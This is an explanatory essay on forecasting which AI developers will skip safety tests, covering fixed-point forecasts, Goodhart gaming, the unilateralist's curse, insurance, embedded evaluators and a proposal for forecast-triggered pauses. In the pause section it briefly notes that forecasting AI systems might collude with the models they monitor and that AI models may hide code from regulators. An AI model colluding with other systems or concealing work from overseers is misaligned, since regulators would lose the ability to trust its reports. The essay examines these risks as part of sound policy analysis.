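Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, argued that a person determined to defy a forecast might be able to do so even if it were kept secret. With the same information and computing power as the forecaster, the person could work out the forecast and do the opposite. David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied the following year that the two might not both have time to finish their calculations, since each has to allow for the other's. Scriven's argument also applies to few executives, because most care more about running their companies than about defying forecasters.

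A published forecast can still be correct, because forecasters can sometimes allow for people's reactions to it in advance. Grunberg and Modigliani showed this in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), as did Herbert Simon in a paper on election forecasts the same year.

Suppose that 1,000 companies have promised to run a safety test. If forecasters predicted that none would skip it, nobody would be watching and 60 per cent would skip it. Each percentage point in the published forecast attracts more scrutiny and lowers the true figure by half a point:

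actual share = 60 − 0.5 × forecast.

Suppose 60 per cent of developers would skip a test if no forecast were published, and publishing a forecast lowers that share by half the percentage forecast. A forecast of 60 per cent would be wrong, because only 30 per cent would then skip the test. A forecast of 30 per cent would also be wrong, because 45 per cent would skip it. A forecast of 40 per cent would be right, because it would lower the share by 20 points, from 60 to 40. A forecast that stays true after everyone has reacted to it is called a fixed point.

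A fixed point must exist if the reaction is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the result jump. The result can't be lower than a forecast of 0 per cent or higher than a forecast of 100 per cent, so without jumps it must equal the forecast somewhere in that range. The proof for several quantities at once uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

There may also be more than one fixed point. Suppose companies copy what they expect their rivals to do, so that the share skipping the test is 3*p*² − 2*p*³, where *p* is the forecast share. Forecasts of 0, 50 and 100 per cent would each come true if published. A forecaster who published 100 per cent would be accurate but would have helped to cause the behaviour.

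The proof shows that a correct forecast exists but not how to find it. A forecaster would have to know how strongly companies react to the forecast, and nobody has measured this for AI developers. The result also doesn't hold in every case. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) shows that even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

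The result can also fail for a single yes-or-no act, because a company either skips a test or runs it. Suppose a company will run the test if the published chance of its skipping it is 50 per cent or more, and will otherwise skip it. If forecasters publish less than 50 per cent, the company skips the test, so they should have published 100. If they publish 50 per cent or more, it runs the test, so they should have published 0. No published number is correct, because the company's reaction jumps from skipping to running at 50 per cent. The forecasters get the best possible Brier score, 0.25, by publishing exactly 50 per cent.

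A forecaster who knew the company's rule could still predict its decision perfectly by keeping the forecast secret. The argument therefore rules out some accurate public forecasts, but it doesn't make the company's decision unpredictable.

Real companies probably react less sharply. If the chance of skipping the test fell steadily from 80 per cent when the forecast was 0 to 20 per cent when it was 100, a forecast of 50 per cent would be correct but nearly useless, because it wouldn't indicate whether the company will skip the test. Executives also can't react to forecasts they never see, and they may never see the price of a contract that hardly anyone trades.

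### Imitating the good signs

A company can also defeat a forecast without changing its conduct, by imitating the signs that forecasters associate with careful companies. Suppose 20 of 100 companies are reckless. Before any imitation, 90 per cent of the careful companies have a detailed safety policy, compared with 30 per cent of the reckless ones. Of the 22 companies without a policy, 14 (64 per cent) are reckless.

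Then a regulator announces that it will inspect companies without a policy. The reckless companies hire consultants to write one, until 90 per cent of them have a policy too. Ten companies now lack one, and two of those are reckless. That is 20 per cent, the same as the base rate, so the lack of a policy no longer helps the regulator identify reckless companies. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control.

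How long an indicator stays useful depends partly on how hard it is for a reckless company to imitate. Such a company can easily write a policy document, but if it cares mainly about winning, it will be less willing to delay a profitable release by a month to finish a test. Past misconduct is also hard to undo, although a company can hide it or appoint an executive with no record.

Indicators that depend on a company's admissions are especially easy to manipulate. For example, Anthropic has said that its old pledge to pause gave it a reason not to announce that a model had crossed a threshold.

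Imitation does less damage when the indicator is itself a safeguard. A company that installs proper monitoring only to impress a regulator still has proper monitoring, but coaching staff to praise management in safety surveys raises a company's score without making anything safer.

A regulator might do better to publish its indicators and check a random sample of companies' claims in detail than to keep the indicators secret. A company flagged by secret indicators would find it hard to contest the decision or fix the problem. With random checks, a reckless company could still copy the paperwork, but it wouldn't know which claims it would have to prove.

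## What use is a prediction that is often wrong?

A prediction that is usually wrong can still be worth acting on if the mistakes do little harm. A regulator could reasonably inspect six companies to catch one that is skipping safety tests, but a newspaper that accused six executives to expose one would do too much harm to the other five. Some decisions don't require predicting which company will take the shortcut.

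### When the name doesn't matter

Suppose that nine frontier developers each have a 5 per cent chance of taking a certain dangerous shortcut this year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them takes it is

1 − 0.95⁹ = 0.37,

or 37 per cent. Over five years it is 90 per cent. If all nine take it together or not at all, the chance is only 5 per cent this year and 23 per cent over five years.

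Real developers are probably somewhere in between, because they share some pressures but not others. If each developer's chance of taking a shortcut is 32 per cent in the one year in ten with a fierce race, and 2 per cent in other years, the average is still 5 per cent. The chance of at least one shortcut in a typical year is then about 25 per cent.

All three cases average 0.45 shortcuts a year, but a government should prepare for them differently. If developers act independently, it should expect one company to take a shortcut about every two years. If they act together, it should expect nine to do so at once every twenty years, which would overwhelm an emergency team built to handle one. The government can make either plan without knowing which developers will take shortcuts, just as a company like Hugging Face can decide how much to spend on defence without guessing whose agents will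 attack it.

### The unilateralist's curse

The developer that takes the shortcut may not be the most selfish one. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine a group whose members all want what is best for the world, and any of whom can act alone. Each estimates how much good an act would do and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. Some estimates will be too high by chance, and one positive estimate is enough for the act to happen. The philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse.

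Suppose five developers are each considering whether to release a model before a safety test is finished. The release would do one unit of net harm, but each developer's estimate contains its own random error, with a standard deviation of one unit. Each has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that the release would do good. The chance that at least one does so is 58 per cent, and with nine developers it would be 79 per cent. If someone had warned that developer about the danger, its release would be a dangerous shortcut even if it meant well. A forecaster who looks only for dishonest executives could easily miss it.

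One remedy is for developers to be more cautious when there are more of them. Under Bostrom and colleagues' assumptions, each of four developers should act only if it expects at least one unit of good. This lowers the chance of the harmful release from about 50 per cent to 9 per cent. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the article, also suggests a majority vote. With five developers, a vote would cut the chance from 58 per cent to 3 per cent. These figures assume independent errors, so the remedies would help less if all the developers had misread the same evidence.

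Acting alone has often turned out well. In a passage quoted in the essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, the philosophers who advise against it admit that history doesn't clearly support them. Their advice seems to imply, for example, that Galileo should have obeyed the Church. But they note that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They also discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. His colleagues with access to the papers would presumably have voted against the leak, but the public might not have. A vote among AI developers would likewise leave out almost everyone their models could harm, and a rule against acting alone could silence employees who want to warn the public.

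The curse also affects agreements that any one member can wreck. If nine developers agree to pause and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of breaking away, the pause has only a 63 per cent chance of holding.

### Are reckless developers too incompetent to matter?

The most reckless AI developers may still be competent enough to build something dangerous. *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book about the dangers of advanced AI, argues that cutting corners often helps a company compete. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015. Boeing's 737 MAX had a flawed flight-control system that, according to the site, managers knew about and played down, and two crashes killed 346 people. Both companies are still among the largest in their industries.

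Two famous companies show that nobody can rely on reckless companies being incompetent for protection. But we can't infer from them that reckless companies are usually competent, because those that failed early never became famous. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, a weaker team can win by giving up enough safety, so recklessness partly makes up for a lack of skill.

Recklessness is less of a concern in developers that are far behind, since cutting corners won't get them a leading model soon. A forecaster should therefore consider a company's capability as well as its recklessness. But weaker models can also cause trouble, as Alibaba's ROME did.

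### What a wrong flag costs

Let *p* be the share of flags that are right (the positive predictive value), *B* the benefit of acting on a right flag, and *C* the cost of acting on a wrong one. Acting on the flags is worthwhile on average if

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

The ratios in this table are guesses, but most reasonable guesses would put the uses in a similar order.

| Use | What a wrong flag costs | *C* / *B* | Share of flags that must be right |
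|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting a company | Some staff time | 1/50 | 2% |
| Setting insurance terms | Too high a premium until the next renewal | 1/20 | 5% |
| Placing outside evaluators | Scarce researchers in the wrong company | 1/10 | 9% |
| Refusing a job or funding | A good candidate or project loses out | 1/2 | 33% |
| Accusing someone publicly | Lasting damage to an innocent person | 5 | 83% |

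In the earlier base-rate example, when 5 per cent of people offended, 16 per cent of those the method flagged were offenders, which would be accurate enough for the first three uses. When 1 per cent offended, only 3 per cent of those flagged were offenders, which would justify inspections at most.

Suppose one of nine developers is skipping a test and a regulator can visit two of them. If the regulator chooses at random, it has a 22 per cent chance of visiting the offender. With a ranking about as good as the Chicago police model (an AUC of 0.75), the chance would be roughly 54 per cent. Nobody has such a ranking for AI developers, but a less accurate one would still be better than choosing at random. The regulator should make some visits at random anyway, partly to find out how common shortcuts are among companies that nobody suspects.

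### Insurance

An insurer can use a forecast to set a price without deciding whether a company is dangerous. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, explains how insurance could make AI developers more careful. An insurer can charge risky customers more, monitor them, make them pay part of any loss, and refuse to cover those that don't follow safety standards.

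Insurance could matter most for disasters that a developer could never pay for. A company with $10 billion in assets might have a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the company can't lose more than it owns, so its expected loss is $100 million a year. It has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. If it had to insure the full amount, a fair premium would be about $1 billion a year, and it would gain from any precaution that lowered the premium by more than the precaution cost.

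However, insured companies may become less careful, because someone else will pay for the damage. Critics of the idea point to insurers that set prices too low to win customers, or encouraged box-ticking and hiding information. Trout thinks the benefits would outweigh this problem only if governments required cover for catastrophes specifically. He would prefer a single specialised insurer jointly owned by the developers, and would ban companies from insuring themselves through a subsidiary. The developers would pay for one another's disasters, so each would have a reason to want the others watched. But there have been too few AI disasters to calculate a reliable premium, so the first prices would be based mostly on judgement.

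### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators who have access to a company's internal information have less need to predict its behavior from public signs. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company was giving a team from METR access similar to its employees'. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), the six researchers have company laptops, office space and the internal tools that Anthropic's own risk teams use. Staff may tell them anything they would tell a colleague working on alignment risk, except for customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. Anthropic can't stop METR from publishing its findings. It can remove information in a few predefined categories, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified.

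Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing finished models could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it happened much earlier in development. Apollo does this kind of evaluation itself and so benefits from the argument, but the incident's timing supports it. An evaluator inside OpenAI might also have heard from the two employees who warned about poor monitoring.

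Anthropic has given independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks, and it compares them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that big banks get whole teams. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", he says. If he is right, evaluators will need to predict where inside the company to look.

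Evaluators also go where companies invite them, which may not be where the risk is highest. Sam Altman had pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment, and on 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but says the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). OpenAI says they fulfil its commitments under the White House accord. A forecast would help here if a government could send evaluators to a company that had not invited them.

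### Jobs, funding and accusations

A board choosing between two candidates for chief executive only has to compare them. If exactly one of them would take a dangerous shortcut, a method with an AUC of 0.75 would give that candidate the higher risk score three times in four. Rejecting a candidate because of the score does little injustice, since neither was entitled to the job. Dismissing a serving executive because of a score would be much harder to defend, and the board should rely instead on what the executive has done. A funder has an easier decision than the board does in either case, because it can pay in stages and stop if the company skips a promised test.

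A public accusation is the worst use of a weak prediction. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) describes a Dutch algorithm for detecting welfare fraud, introduced in 2013, that led to false accusations against 30,000 parents. Some ended up owing hundreds of thousands of euros. Many decisions relied on incorrect data, which the parents could not challenge. The prime minister and his cabinet eventually resigned.

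AI executives can defend themselves better than those parents could, but corrections rarely get as much attention as accusations. A critic who suspects a company can publish a fact that anyone can check, such as a missing risk rating, instead of making a prediction. Publishing it may change the company's conduct.

### Forecasts that trigger a pause

*Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, by the economist Jason Abaluck (June 2026), proposes a six-step plan for letting forecasts trigger regulation before a disaster or a dangerous test result.

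1. A government agency or its contractor builds several forecasting systems from different frontier models.
2. Every frontier developer gives the systems read-only access to its code, training runs and research notes. They run on secure computers without outside network access, and release only probabilities and sealed explanations for the regulator.
3. Each system estimates the chance of specific disasters within one, three, six and twelve months if the developer continues as planned.
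4. A rule written in advance combines the estimates into one figure, for example by taking the highest.
5. If this figure passes a threshold, the developer has to pause frontier development while people audit it.
6. Work resumes once the forecast risk of resuming has stayed lower for a fixed period.

In Abaluck's sample question, OpenAI releases a future model, GPT-7, to the public before June 2028 without enhanced safeguards against biological misuse. The systems would estimate the chance that, by June 2029, at least a million people die in an incident to which the model substantially contributed. Because the question assumes that OpenAI takes this shortcut, a regulator would still need a separate forecast of whether it would.

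The plan's biggest weakness is that nobody can check its most important forecasts. If nine developers each had a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster in a year, researchers could expect to wait about eleven years for the first case. Abaluck would test the systems on more frequent events, such as release dates and minor security incidents, but a system that predicts release dates well may predict pandemics poorly. He finds that the best AI forecasters are about as accurate as the median member of the public and worse than superforecasters, so he wants superforecasters to make predictions alongside them for now.

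The forecasting systems might also collude with the models they are watching. Abaluck would use forecasting models from different sources and keep developers from learning which ones. He proposes heavy penalties for companies that hide information, but accepts that regulators probably can't entirely prevent AI models from hiding code. Executives could discuss a shortcut by phone and never mention it in the research notes.

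He doesn't specify the threshold, except to say that a risk of extinction above 10 per cent within a year would demand immediate action. Even if forecasts of exactly 10 per cent were perfectly calibrated, nine in ten of the pauses they triggered would stop work that would not have caused the disaster. That could still be a good policy when the alternative is a 10 per cent chance of extinction. But each pause would look like a false alarm afterwards, and the regulator could never prove which one had prevented extinction.

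### The case against predicting individuals

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues object to "predictive optimization", their term for using machine learning to predict people's futures and making decisions about them based on those predictions. They examined eight widely used systems, including tools for setting bail, choosing job applicants and investigating families, and found at least partial evidence of the same seven problems in each. Most of these problems would also affect a system for judging AI executives.

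| Problem | Example from the paper | With AI executives |
|---|---|---|
| A good prediction can lead to a bad decision | Higher bail can make defendants more likely to reoffend | Replacing an executive may leave the impossible deadline in place |
| The data measure something else | Arrests stand in for crimes | Admitted incidents stand in for shortcuts |
| The tool moves to a new setting | Courts used a bail tool where violent reoffending was over ten times rarer than in its data | A board borrows a formula from finance or policing |
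| Accuracy is low | A hospital tool advertised with an AUC of at least 0.76 scored 0.63 | No one has tested a method at all |
| Errors fall unequally | A calibrated tool can't give groups with different base rates equal false positive rates | Companies that disclose more may get more false flags |
| People can't contest the result | Dutch parents could not correct false data | A secret score would leave an executive nothing to answer |
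| People game the tool | Job applicants fill their CVs with keywords | Companies copy the paperwork of careful rivals |

The researchers conclude that anyone who wants to use such a system should have to justify it first. Their argument doesn't strictly cover forecasts about companies or judgements people make without machine learning. They accept that the required standard depends on the stakes, and that refusing someone an opportunity needs less justification than imposing a burden.

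Boards and regulators have to judge people anyway. A board can't appoint a chief executive without some view of how they will behave, and the paper acknowledges that human judgement is noisy, costly and biased. It reports that COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, was no more accurate than people with little or no knowledge of criminal justice, which reflects badly on the tool but gives little reason to trust human judgement more.

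The reply justifies making some prediction, but not hiding it or punishing people because of it. A board that assesses candidates against a written list could show each candidate the result and let them respond. For inspections, some of the alternatives that Wang, Kapoor and colleagues suggest would work well, such as simple categories and partial lotteries. A regulator could inspect every company above a certain size, or draw lots among them, without judging anyone's character.

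### Rules for everyone

A rule that binds every developer makes it less important to know which ones are dangerous. The table compares such a rule with stopping one company, both when nine developers are equally risky and when one of the nine is ten times as risky as each of the others. Each figure is the chance that at least one developer takes a shortcut in a year.

| Action | All nine at 5% | One at 25%, eight at 2.5% |
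|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 37% | 39% |
| Stop the riskiest company | 34% | 18% |
| Stop one of the others by mistake | 34% | 37% |
| Halve every company's risk with a rule | 20% | 21% |

If the companies are equally risky, the rule is clearly better. If one is much worse, stopping that company works slightly better than the rule, but the regulator would have to pick the right company about 87 per cent of the time to match the rule. None of the methods tested on other professions comes close to that accuracy.

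Prediction saves more money when there are many people to watch and most of them are harmless. American regulators can't closely examine hundreds of thousands of financial advisers every year, so they save a great deal by starting with those who have a record of misconduct. Prediction would save much less with only nine AI developers. If an inspection cost $2 million, inspecting all nine would cost $18 million, and inspecting only the three most suspicious would save $12 million at the risk of missing the offender. Limiting a more expensive measure, such as a long halt in development, to one company would save far more, but choosing the wrong company would also do far more harm.

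Rules can also reduce the pressure to take shortcuts, because a developer that runs a required test doesn't fall behind rivals that have to run it too. This works only if regulators catch developers that skip the test, so they would still need predictions to decide which developers to check most closely. A national rule also doesn't cover developers in other countries. Bostrom and colleagues point out in the 2013 version of their article that obeying national laws can move the unilateralist's curse to the level of countries, since the country where a risky project is viewed most favorably is most likely to allow it.
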